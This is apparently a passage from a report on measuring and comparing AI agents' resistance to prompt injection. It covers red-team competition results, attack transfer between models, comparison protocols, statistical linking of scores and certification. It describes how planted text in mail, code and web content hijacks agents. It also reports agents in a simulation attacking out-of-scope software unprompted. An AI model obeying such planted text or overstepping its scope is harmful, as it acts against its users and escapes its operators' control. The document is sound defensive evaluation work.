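The ratings ranked companies by risk, at least at the lower end. The analysts didn't check calibration, since a rating of 650 isn't a forecast of any particular incident rate. They also don't mention adjusting for company size. Large companies have more computers to misconfigure and may attract more attackers, which could explain part of the pattern.

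When the analysts ranked Bitsight's overall rating and its components by how strongly they correlated with incidents, the overall rating came fifth and the speed of fixing flaws came first. The best predictors had small weights in the overall rating. Bitsight needed incident data to learn which weights to change, and it planned to revise its formula partly because of these results.

The study lists no funder. Bitsight supplied the ratings, and Marsh McLennan did the analysis without giving Bitsight access to its claims data. Both companies had something to gain from a positive result, because Bitsight sells ratings and Marsh McLennan arranges insurance. SecurityScorecard, a rival of Bitsight, carried out a similar study with Marsh McLennan, described in *Reduce Cyber Risk with the Predictive Power of Security Ratings*.

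The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is the better model because it produces probabilities. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues introduced it in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) to estimate the chance that attackers would exploit a software vulnerability within a year of its disclosure. Security staff found a year too long for deciding what to fix next, so later versions forecast exploitation over the next 30 days.

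Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) tested the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) on 192,035 vulnerabilities in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*. They fitted the model to data up to the end of October 2022, made forecasts on 1 December and compared them with the attacks that sensors recorded over the next 30 days. Attackers targeted 78.5% of the vulnerabilities with a forecast probability of at least 36%. Those targeted vulnerabilities made up 67.8% of all the vulnerabilities attacked in that period.

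The forecasts were also well calibrated, with observed rates close to forecast rates across the whole range. The Brier score was 0.016. Attackers targeted about 4% of all the vulnerabilities that month, so forecasting that rate for every vulnerability would have scored about 0.04.

The researchers also tested the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's standard severity rating. If security staff had fixed everything rated 9.7 or higher out of 10, only 6.5% of their fixes would have been for vulnerabilities that attackers targeted that month. On a 0-to-1 measure of the whole ranking, the severity rating scored 0.05 and EPSS scored 0.78, while a random order would have scored about 0.04.

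The severity of an attack therefore predicts its likelihood very poorly, at least for software flaws. A severity-weighted score for agents could likewise fail if researchers checked it against a count of incidents. A fairer test would compare the plain success rates with the number of incidents and the weighted score with the losses.

EPSS was possible because four organisations with worldwide sensor networks shared 6.4 million observations of attempted exploitation. Every public vulnerability also has a standard identifier, so researchers could match those observations to descriptions, severity ratings and published attack code. But the sensors detect only attacks they have been programmed to recognise, and they record failed attempts as well as successful ones. Outsiders can't fully check the work because, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, the organisation behind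 EPSS doesn't share its data, model or code.

Nothing comparable exists yet for agents. An injection arrives as ordinary text in a mailbox or a code file, and most organisations have no sensor that would record it. Injections also lack identifiers like those given to software vulnerabilities, which would let two companies recognise that the same attack hit them both. Agents also change quickly, so one scored in January may behave differently by June. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a single ChatGPT model's time in service than between one model and the next, though updates to the model's instructions may explain some of that.

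An easier first step would be to use sensors for real attacks, as EPSS does. Researchers could set up decoy mailboxes and code projects, collect the injections that attackers plant there, and replay them on many agents whose scores they had frozen beforehand. This would show within months whether the scores predict which agents fall for real attacks, though it wouldn't measure harm.

### Harm without an attacker

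In several incidents in 2026, agents that AI laboratories were running or testing reached real systems on their own, with no outside attacker. OpenAI's deployment tests can miss this kind of problem. According to a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods showed unwanted behaviour that the company's deployment tests had missed.

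Attack resistance doesn't measure whether an agent will exceed its scope without a planted instruction. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, all without any planted instruction. An agent that ignored every injection in a test could still do the same.

A validation study therefore has to record the cause of each incident. Suppose that, from one version of an agent to the next, incidents caused by attackers fall from ten to four, but incidents that nobody provoked rise from one to eight. The total rises from 11 to 12. If the researchers counted all the incidents together, a score that correctly predicted better resistance to attack would look wrong. An operator who relied on that score alone would have had no warning of the eight unprovoked incidents.

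## Comparing agents from different providers

Nobody has incident data showing which company's agent is safer, so buyers have to compare agents by their results in attack tests. These comparisons can easily mislead, because any difference in how testers treated two agents can look like a difference in resistance to attacks.

### A competition with hidden names

Gray Swan's competition on indirect prompt injection, whose organisers published the results in March 2026, was carefully designed to treat models equally. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Participants picked a model and one of 41 scenarios, in which an agent was partway through a legitimate job such as writing a product review or contributing to a software project. They then wrote text that an outsider could have planted where the agent would read it. The organisers hid the models'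 names so that participants could not favour or target a particular company.

For each attack that participants submitted, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by comparing its tool call with the one the attacker wanted. A language model then graded the agent's visible reply, for instance on whether it hid the attack from the user. An attack had to pass every check that applied to its scenario.

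The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which is still a current model. The results exclude four pilot scenarios. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the other 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. The correlation between the ASR and scores on a difficult science test was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

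The second judge, which checks the agent's reply, widens the relative gap between the two Claude models. Of the harmful actions by Opus 4.5, 23.7% also passed this check, compared with 41.9% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Dividing each model's ASR by that share gives a rate of harmful actions of about 2.1% for Opus and 3.1% for Haiku. Haiku is therefore 2.6 times as vulnerable as Opus by the official rate, but only about 1.5 times as vulnerable to an attacker who doesn't care whether the user finds out.

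The competition also lacked several controls:

- **Reasoning.** The organisers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning by default, but one of the 13 was Kimi K2 Thinking, the reasoning version of that model. They couldn't test every model both ways.
- **Effort.** Gemini 2.5 Pro faced about 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 about 12,000, while GPT-5.1 joined only for the second wave. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so each model's rate depends on where a few skilled attackers spent their time.
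- **Scenarios.** DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and SecAlign 70B can't process images, so they skipped the eight scenarios in which the agent operates a computer screen. Those were Gemini 2.5 Pro's weakest area, with an ASR of 16.2%, compared with 8.9% for tool use. It would still have come last without them, but by less.
- **Denominator.** The organisers divided successes by all chats, including those that participants never submitted for judging. Most of these were probably obvious failures. But if people experiment more with one model before submitting anything, its ASR falls even though it is no more resistant.

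Differences in attacker effort don't seem to explain the models' ranking. The more vulnerable models hadn't attracted more attackers, and the order stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated. The organisers still warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment, partly because attackers spread their effort unevenly over models and strategies.

A different attacker can change those rates greatly. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI trained for internal use. On a replica of the competition, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios it tried, none of which it had seen in training. Human attackers had succeeded in only a small share of those scenarios.

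Gray Swan has since held more rounds, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists for the first quarter of 2026 and for April, June, July and August. The October relaunch offered $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes a newer three-week Gray Swan challenge, sponsored by several developers, that targets production agent harnesses, the software that customers use.

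### Where the attacks come from

The successful attacks from the March results could be saved and used to test new models. The organisers tried this with 2,679 attacks, taking at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran them on all 13 models in the competition and on two others.

The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on 44% to 81% of tries against the other models. None of the 276 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, though they worked on 25% to 64% of tries against other vulnerable models. CAISI concludes from the data that attacks tend to transfer from resistant models to weak ones, but not the other way around.

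A model's result therefore depends on which models the testers used to collect the attacks. A tester could accurately report any of three attack success rates for Opus 4.5: 2.5% on the full set, 0% on only the attacks collected using Qwen3 VL, or at least 12% on only those collected using Claude Sonnet 4.5.

People had developed most of the attacks in the full set against weaker models, because more attacks had succeeded against those models. The set included 344 attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 developed against Opus 4.5. When the organisers repeated attacks on the same Claude models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again. So at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes against Opus 4.5 came from the 44 attacks developed against it, which made up 1.6% of the set.

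Leaving each model's own attacks out of its score would favor Opus 4.5, which would then never face the attacks that had beaten it. Those attacks are the strongest in the set, and every other model would still face them. It is better to report the ASR separately for each source, or to collect the attacks from models outside the comparison.

The re-run also changed the models' ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the most vulnerable model in the competition by a wide margin, but its ASR of 45% in the re-run was lower than Qwen3 VL's 53% and Nova 1 Premier's 51%. One possible reason is the limit of nine attacks per combination, which gives less weight to scenarios where a model failed repeatedly.

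Reusing successful attacks also raises the rates. Across all attempts in the competition, 0.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, the same model's ASR was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The two tests differ in other ways too, but if one company reported the 0.5% and another the 4.7%, the difference would mostly come from how the testers chose the attacks.

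### Whether an order carries over to other attackers

Hofer and colleagues claim that the ranking of models holds under the same attacker, tasks and deployment types, even if the scores are too low. Their attacker writes new attacks for each model, which largely avoids the bias from reusing old attacks. Most buyers will take the claim to mean that the ranking also holds for real attackers, but the evidence for that is mixed.

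Snyk's scores rank two pairs of models in the opposite order from other tests. In its August snapshot, Snyk rated GPT 5.6 Terra slightly less risky than GPT 5.5, at 83 against 92. But in results that Schneier on Security quotes from Anthropic, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 30.4% of the time against Terra and 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5. Snyk also gave GPT 5.2 a much better score than GPT-OSS 120B, at 136 against 316. But the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that indirect attacks succeeded about 66% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 30.9% of the time against "OSS-120B", presumably the same model as Snyk's.

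The paper attributes OSS-120B's low figure to a weakness, its limited context, which causes the model to miss the injected text rather than resist it. Snyk's overall score also covers direct attacks and weights results by severity, so neither contradiction proves that either test is wrong. But the contradictions show that a buyer mainly worried about injections shouldn't rely on Snyk's overall ranking.

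Comparisons also depend on the form of the attack. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 models from five companies, using single-message attacks and attacks spread over a conversation.

| Model | ASR with one message | ASR over a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
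| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 swapped places, but this may be chance. The study had 1,456 conversations, or about 97 per model if Cisco divided them evenly, and a gap of 8.5 percentage points isn't statistically significant with samples of that size. The reversal between Grok and Nova Micro is far too large to be chance. Nova Micro was nearly twice as vulnerable as Grok to single messages, but Grok was nearly three times as vulnerable in conversations.

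The order can also change with the number of attempts, as it did for the two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini.

Some differences between providers appeared in both the competition and the re-run. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in both, and the Claude family led both times, with Grok 4 and the GPT models behind it in the re-run. Results from a shared attacker can support broad groupings like these. Testers who rank models within a group should show that the order holds for at least two kinds of attacker and more than one attack budget.

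### A protocol for fair comparison

Most of the problems so far have known remedies, which testers can apply before the first attack:

1. Every agent gets the same legitimate tasks and attack goals. If some agents can't attempt a goal, the main comparison uses only the goals that all of them can attempt.
2. Every model runs in the same harness with the same tools, instructions and reasoning setting. In Cisco's study, switching on reasoning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's ASR in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%, a bigger change than the gap between many pairs of companies.
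3. The attacker gets the same number of attempts, computing power and preparation for each agent, and adapts to each one. It also starts afresh each time. If it keeps what it has learned, the last agent in line faces a better attacker than the first.
4. Safeguards outside the model are either on for every agent or off for every agent.
5. The tests take place over the same few days, and the testers record the exact version and date of every agent.
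6. People check a sample of verdicts for each agent separately, and the testers correct each rate for the judge's errors.

The choice of judge alone can create a gap between scores. On the same benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 19.6% with a language-model judge and 15.4% with a rule-based check.

Because every agent faces the same goals, the analysis should compare the agents goal by goal. Suppose attackers reach 30 of 200 goals with agent A and 20 with agent B. If the testers treat these as unrelated samples, the 95% interval for the five-point difference runs from −1.5 to 11.5 points, so there may be no difference. Now suppose attackers reached 16 of the goals with both agents, 14 only with A and four only with B. The paired interval runs from 0.9 to 9.1 points, which excludes zero. The 16 shared goals don't help show which agent is better, and the paired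 method stops them from adding noise.

Ranks need intervals as well. Testers can resample whole goals a few thousand times, recalculate the ranking each time and report the range of ranks that each agent occupies in 95% of the samples. For five agents with ASRs of 2%, 9%, 10%, 11% and 30% on 200 goals, the first and last places would hardly ever change, but each of the other three could come second, third or fourth. The test therefore doesn't justify listing those three in a definite order on a leaderboard.

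Comparing every pair of agents on a large leaderboard will also produce some false differences. Thirteen agents form 78 pairs. If all 13 were equally resistant, testing every pair at the usual 5% significance level would produce about four "significant" differences on average. Testers need to use a stricter threshold or, before testing, name the few pairs they care about.

### Models and products

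A company choosing a model for its own agent should run each candidate in the same harness with outside safeguards off. If it is buying a finished agent instead, it should test each product as customers get it, with its own harness, filters and approval steps. In both cases, the attacker's goals and budget and the success criterion have to be the same for every model or product compared.

Gray Swan's March results compare models rather than products, and the organisers asked some companies to turn off filters that normally run by default. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) comes closer to comparing products, because it tests the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It measures how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and a buyer can act on a dollar figure more easily than on a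 percentage. Testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These are direct attacks, so the results don't measure how well an agent would resist a planted instruction.

Comparing one provider's agent with safeguards to another's without them can change which one appears safer. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's browser test, Opus 5 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 3.70% without the company's additional safeguards, and that no attack succeeded with them on. A hypothetical rival with an ASR of 2% and no safeguards would look worse than the protected Opus 5 but better than the unprotected one.

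The harness sometimes makes little difference. In the *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had an ASR of 9.5% in Anthropic's own harness and 12.5% in OpenClaw, which isn't tied to one company's models. GPT-5.2 had an ASR of 66.2% in OpenAI's harness and 65.0% in OpenClaw. Opus 4.6 was therefore far more resistant than GPT-5.2, whether each ran in its own company's harness or in OpenClaw. The harness matters more for some other models, such as DeepSeek, which had a 17-point gap between harnesses in the *EvoRiskBench* tests.

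A product's provider may ban an account that sends many attacks. Testers who get special permission to continue are measuring a weaker product than real attackers face. They should count each ban and add the time and cost of opening a new account to the attacker's budget.

### Linking tests that used different attacks

Often nobody has tested the two agents under the same conditions, which makes their scores hard to compare. For example, Gray Swan reported attack success rates of 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model, in an earlier agent competition, and 0.5% to 8.5% in its March 2026 competition. The models, scenarios and success criteria all changed between the two competitions, so these ranges can't show whether models became more resistant.

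Exam boards have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers, and they have a standard solution, often called the Rasch model. Applied to attacks, it gives each attack a strength s and each agent a resistance r, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − r))

An attack whose strength equals the agent's resistance works half the time. Rearranging the formula gives the resistance from a measured rate p:

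r = s − ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose agent A has an ASR of 12% against attacks of strength 0, and agent B has an ASR of 18% against attacks of strength 1. For A, ln(0.12/0.88) is −2.0, so its resistance is 2.0. For B, ln(0.18/0.82) is −1.5, so its resistance is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Agent B is more resistant, and its ASR was higher only because it faced stronger attacks. Against attacks of strength 0, its ASR would be about 7.5%.

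The attack strengths of 0 and 1 have to be estimated from test results. If one laboratory tests only agent A with its own attacks and another tests only agent B with different ones, nobody can tell from the results whether an agent is weak or the attacks on it were strong. Adding 3 to both B's resistance and the strength of every attack in the second laboratory leaves every predicted rate the same, so the model fits the data equally well whether B's resistance is 2.5 or 5.5.

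Two laboratories can place their agents on the same scale by using anchor attacks, which both run with the same harness, judge and number of attempts. Suppose the first laboratory's attacks are the anchors, and their strength is set to 0. The second laboratory runs them on agent B and gets an ASR of 7.5%, which gives B a resistance of 2.5. Its own attacks succeeded 18% of the time on the same agent, so their strength must be 1. The second laboratory can then test agents C and D with only its own attacks and still place them on the same scale as agent A.

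The link is only as precise as the anchor results. With 200 independent anchor attempts on each agent, the estimated difference in resistance between A and B is 0.5, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.2. For an estimate of this size, the interval would exclude zero only with about 350 or more attempts per agent.

The anchors also have to work in the same way for both agents. If B's developer has trained it on them, they become weaker against B alone, and the scores will overstate B's resistance to other attacks. Testers should keep anchors private, take them from several source models and check that they give consistent results. If A is more resistant to half the anchors and B to the other half, no single scale describes both agents, and testers should report separate results for each type of attack.

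The competition data partly support a single scale. The gap in resistance between Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is about 2.9 when calculated from their competition rates and about 3.5 from their re-run rates, even though the rates were many times higher in the re-run. But Gemini moved from last place to third from last, which couldn't happen if a single number fully described each model. The gaps are also approximate because they are calculated from average rates, and the formula is exact only for attacks of equal strength. A proper analysis would estimate a separate strength for each attack.

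### How published comparisons measure up

Developers now publish a lot about prompt injection, but they rarely report results from the same tests. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies. Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 4.8 on attacks from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, on Gray Swan's automated attack tool, and on Anthropic's own browser test with 129 environments. OpenAI reported results for GPT-5.5 on an internal test of connectors, which link the model to outside services, so the difference between the two companies' percentages would be meaningless.

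Anthropic's results for Opus 5 are more useful because they also show how other companies' models performed under the same attacks. The Space Lab describes the test as 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The table combines The Space Lab's account with the figures that Schneier on Security quotes.

| Model | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
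| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The comparison uses a shared set of attacks and an equal number of attempts, two important parts of the protocol, but it lacks the required attacker that adapts to each model. A fixed set of attacks would also favour Opus 5 if most of them had originally succeeded against weaker models.

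Anthropic proposed the 2026 competition and has an interest in the result. The organisers give each laboratory, not only Anthropic, the attacks that worked on its own models. Any company that trains on such attacks will do better on a test that contains them.

The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and Sol is unlikely to come from these problems alone, because *EvoRiskBench* found a gap of about the same size using different attacks. But Gong and colleagues found the opposite order for attacks with goals unrelated to the user's task, so the lead doesn't extend to every kind of attack. The difference between 2.0% and 2.6% at the top of the table is too small to interpret with only 28 scenarios.

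OpenAI reports much better results for Sol than Anthropic does. According to Help Net Security, Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and its accuracy is above 97% on several tests of indirect injection. In Anthropic's comparison, Sol fails on 3.1% of single attempts, a rate about 60 times as high. Both figures can be correct because the tests use different kinds of attacks. OpenAI has also trained its models on GPT-Red's attacks since GPT-5.3, so the 0.05% can't be used to rank Sol against another company's model that wasn't trained on them.

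Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon has a different weakness. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi calls the model's resistance to prompt injection world class but complains that the report switches between two older Gemini models as the comparison, so that Argon always wins. His clearest example is about flattery of the user, not injection, but a developer that can choose the baseline after seeing the results can make a new model look like an improvement. The protocol therefore needs to fix the list of agents in advance.

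Independent testing supports Argon's strong result. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which appeared in late 2026, covers 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the ASR within 15 attacks was 2.3% for Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models were close behind, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was last at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

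The tracker is the closest of these comparisons to the protocol. Gray Swan tests all the providers and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model finished last on injection, so that result shows no sign of favouritism. The order of Argon and Carbon can't be interpreted without an interval. Argon's 2.3% also doesn't show that it is slightly worse than Opus 5, which scored 2.0% in July, unless both tests used the same attacks or shared some anchors.

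CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models. The DeepSeek models were easier to trick into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login details. Unlike developers that publish their own comparisons, CAISI doesn't sell models, but it isn't disinterested either, because it is a US government agency comparing foreign products with domestic ones.

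Other tests also suggest that DeepSeek models are more vulnerable than leading US models. In the competition, participants broke every scenario that DeepSeek V3.1 faced, and in *EvoRiskBench* a newer DeepSeek model had the highest average ASR of the three models. But GPT-5.6 Sol's average was close to DeepSeek's, and Claude Opus 5's was far lower than either. Leading US models therefore differ too much for a buyer to treat them as one group.

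The results of comparisons like CAISI's may also depend on whether filters are running during the test. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without filters, whereas most people use the leading US models through their developers' services, which may add filters that the customer never sees. A tester who leaves those filters on is comparing an unfiltered model with a filtered product. That may be what a buyer needs to know, but it isn't evidence that one model had better safety training than the other.

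In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published their findings that August. The models are long out of date, and the companies tested for different things, so the results can't be used to rank them. Much of the work also looked at how models behave without an attacker. The design is still worth copying because it can measure the advantage a company's model has on that company's own tests.

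Suppose two companies each attack both models with the same goals and budget:

| | ASR against company A's model | ASR against company B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Company A's attackers | 5% | 15% |
| Company B's attackers | 10% | 4% |

Each company could publish its own row of results and truthfully claim to have the safer model. On the linking model's scale, B's model looks less resistant by 1.2 in A's tests, and A's model looks less resistant by 1.0 in B's. The real difference in resistance is half the difference between these gaps, only 0.1 in A's favour. The average of the gaps, 1.1, is the home advantage, which cuts the odds of a successful attack to about a third when a company tests its own model.

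## Updating the score and using it in decisions

Developers change their agents often, so even a fair comparison can go out of date within weeks. Testers then have many results for the old version and few for the new one, and must decide how much weight to give the old results.

If nothing relevant has changed, testers can combine old results with new ones. Four quarterly tests of 200 independent attempts each give as much information as one test of 800. A series of tests also shows how much the score varies when the agent stays the same, how much it usually changes after a new release, and whether weaknesses return after the developer has fixed them. Testers can then tell whether a rise in the attack success rate (ASR) from 2% to 4% is unusual.

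### Which old results still apply

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents. In July 2026, it advised the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, on when a financial institution should reassess an agent. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* recommends reassessment after changes to the agent's model, instructions, tools, permissions, memory or safeguards, and after new threats or incidents. AIUC generally prefers retesting only what a change affects, provided the institution can show that the rest is unaffected.

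| Change | What the old results are still good for | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | A rough forecast of the new ASR | Every goal, starting with the attacks that worked before |
| New instructions | A rough forecast, unless the instructions change what the agent may do | Goals that the instructions mention, and a sample of the others |
| New tool or permission | Goals that the tool doesn't make easier | Goals that the tool makes possible, and attacks that can arrive through it |
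| New safeguard that only blocks actions | A rough upper limit against the same attacker | Attacks adapted to the safeguard |
| New kind of attack | Resistance to the older attacks | Every serious goal, using the new attack |

Suppose testers have tried hundreds of times to make a personnel agent send a record to an outside address, and every attempt failed because the agent couldn't send email. Once the agent gets an email tool, those failures are no evidence that it will resist the same attacks.

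### A discounted update

A new model version is the hardest case, because it may behave almost like the old one or very differently. Suppose 6 of 600 attempts succeeded before a model change and 4 of 100 after it. Counting all attempts equally gives an ASR of 1.4%, which could hide a real deterioration. The new data alone give 4%, but based on only four successes.

A compromise is to count each old attempt as a fraction, w, of a new one:

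updated ASR = (w × old successes + new successes) / (w × old attempts + new attempts)

With w = 1/4, the old results count as 1.5 successes in 150 attempts, and the updated ASR is 5.5/250 = 2.2%.

| Weight on old data | Successes / attempts | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 700 | 1.4% | 0.8% to 2.6% |
| 1/4 | 5.5 / 250 | 2.2% | 1.0% to 4.9% |
| 0 | 4 / 100 | 4.0% | 1.6% to 9.8% |

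These are Wilson intervals, and the middle one takes the chosen weight as correct.

The right weight depends on how much the true ASR usually changes between versions. Call the typical change d, and let v be the sampling variance of the old rate, which is p(1 − p)/n. As a forecast for the new version, the old rate then has an error variance of v + d², so its attempts should count for

w = v / (v + d²)

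For 6 successes in 600 attempts, the square root of v is about 0.4 percentage points. A weight of 1/4 is therefore right if a new version typically moves the ASR by about 0.7 points. Testers can estimate d from earlier releases, after subtracting the variation due to sampling. Without earlier releases, they have to guess d and should publish the result for several weights.

Having more old attempts reduces the sampling error but not the uncertainty about what the update changed. If d is 0.7 points and the old ASR was 1%, the old results should never count as more than about 200 attempts, even if the testers made 6,000. The weight also falls with each update, to 1/7 after two updates of this size.

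Testers should fix the weight before they see the new results. Otherwise, a developer unhappy with 4% could pick a weight that brings the ASR down to an acceptable level. Testers should also decide in advance when to discard the old results, for example when a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Here, if the update had changed nothing, there would be a 4% chance of finding four or more of the ten successes in the last 100 attempts, so the testers would discard the old results and report an ASR of 4%. Because that chance is close to the 5% cutoff, running more attempts on the new version would settle the question better than arguing about the weight.

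Evaluators should also discard the history if the new model comes from a different family, if the old record doesn't identify the version and settings, or if the success criterion has changed and nobody can judge the old attempts again. The old successful attacks are still worth keeping, because replaying them takes little effort and any that still work are direct evidence about the new version.

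### Why trends mislead

An agent's score can improve every quarter without the agent becoming much safer, because developers can train against attacks that stay the same.

Scores also cluster near zero as agents improve, and changes in low rates are hard to detect. Testers need about 80 independent attempts on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the ASR from 40% to 20%. For a fall from 0.4% to 0.2%, they need about 11,700. The risk halves in both cases, but most tests would not detect the second improvement or an equally large deterioration.

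The usual response, a stronger attacker or more goals, moves the score as well, so Hofer and colleagues treat their scores as versioned measurements. To connect one version of a test to the next, testers can run both on the same agent at the same time. In this invented example, they did so in July:

| | ASR on the old test | ASR on the new test |
|---|---|---|
| January's agent | 10% | not tested |
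| July's agent | 6% | 15% |

The overlap shows that the agent improved on the old test and that the new test is harder, so comparing January's 10% with July's 15% would wrongly suggest that the agent had become worse. Under the Rasch model, January's agent would have had an ASR of about 24% on the new test. The testers can check this directly if the developer kept a copy of that agent.

A downloaded open model is also useful as a fixed reference, because its developer can't update the testers' copy. If its ASR rises from 30% to 45% under a new version of the test with the same harness and settings, the test has become harder.

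Testers repeat anchor attacks in every round so that they can compare results over a longer period. But each use gives the developer another chance to record the attacks. Testers can guard against this by randomly splitting a large pool of attacks into an anchor set and several sealed batches, then opening a new batch each quarter. The random split makes the batches about equally strong, so a much lower ASR on the anchors than on a fresh batch suggests that the developer has trained on the anchors. The sealed batches still become outdated, because they don't include methods that attackers invented after the testers built the pool.

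### Gaming the score

A developer can get a better score without making its agent safer by testing many variants and submitting only the best result. Suppose it makes 200 attempts on each of ten variants, all with a true ASR of 5%. By chance, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 2.8%. To prevent this, evaluators can require developers to register every run before it starts and to publish the number of runs. An outside tester can also repeat the test on the chosen variant with fresh attempts, which brings the expected result back to 5%.

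Tuning to the test is harder to police, because a developer may do it in good faith by fixing every failure the test reveals. Those fixes are a good reason to run the test. But if the testers then repeat the same attacks, they learn whether the fixes worked but little about the weaknesses the first test missed, so the next score needs to be based on different attacks.

If many developers tune to the same test, their agents may also end up with the same remaining weaknesses. In Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re similarly argues that efforts to raise scores on narrow benchmarks can make models more alike and so concentrate insurers' risk.

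The best argument for publishing attacks is that outsiders can check the test. Researchers found the faults in Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo because they could run and inspect both. Publication also helps smaller developers who can't afford their own attackers. But criminals can use a published attack on agents that nobody has fixed yet, and developers can train their agents on it.

Testers can resolve much of this conflict by publishing in stages. They can publish their method, success criteria and counts for each goal immediately, while keeping the current attacks private. They can give working attacks to the affected developers at once and publish them when they retire the batch, after the developers have had time to respond. Until then, an independent auditor with access to the attacks can check them for faults.

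### AIUC-1, certification and insurance

AIUC is one of the few companies that link adversarial tests to insurance. When it launched in July 2025, Fortune (2025) described its standard, AIUC-1, as a way to give businesses the kind of trust signals they expect in cloud security.

The July 2026 release has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Six of them call for outside testing, which covers adversarial attacks, harmful output, out-of-scope output, customer-defined risks, false information and tool use. In the tool tests, the assessor tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data or make decisions beyond its scope. ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, says the process involves thousands of adversarial simulations.

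The standard requires these tests at least every three months. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification* says a certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the company keeps up the quarterly testing. But *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results.

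External auditors assess the company's controls. BSI, for example, audits governance, policies and processes. AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the evidence. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC also helps the company fix any gaps before testing begins.

Zeltser objects that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The certified company also chooses its auditor and which agent to submit. He compares this with the credit ratings that issuers paid for before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt their own insurance business. That incentive is real, but its strength depends on how much of a loss AIUC shares, because the insurer Beazley backs the policies.

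Another limitation is that none of the 51 requirements sets a maximum attack success rate (ASR). The standard requires testing and recommends following up on the findings, but a buyer can't tell from the certificate alone whether the ASR was below 10%, let alone 1%. The standard also recommends restricting access to test records, so a buyer has to ask for the numbers. AIUC says that certification doesn't guarantee safety, and discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can give many institutions false confidence at once.

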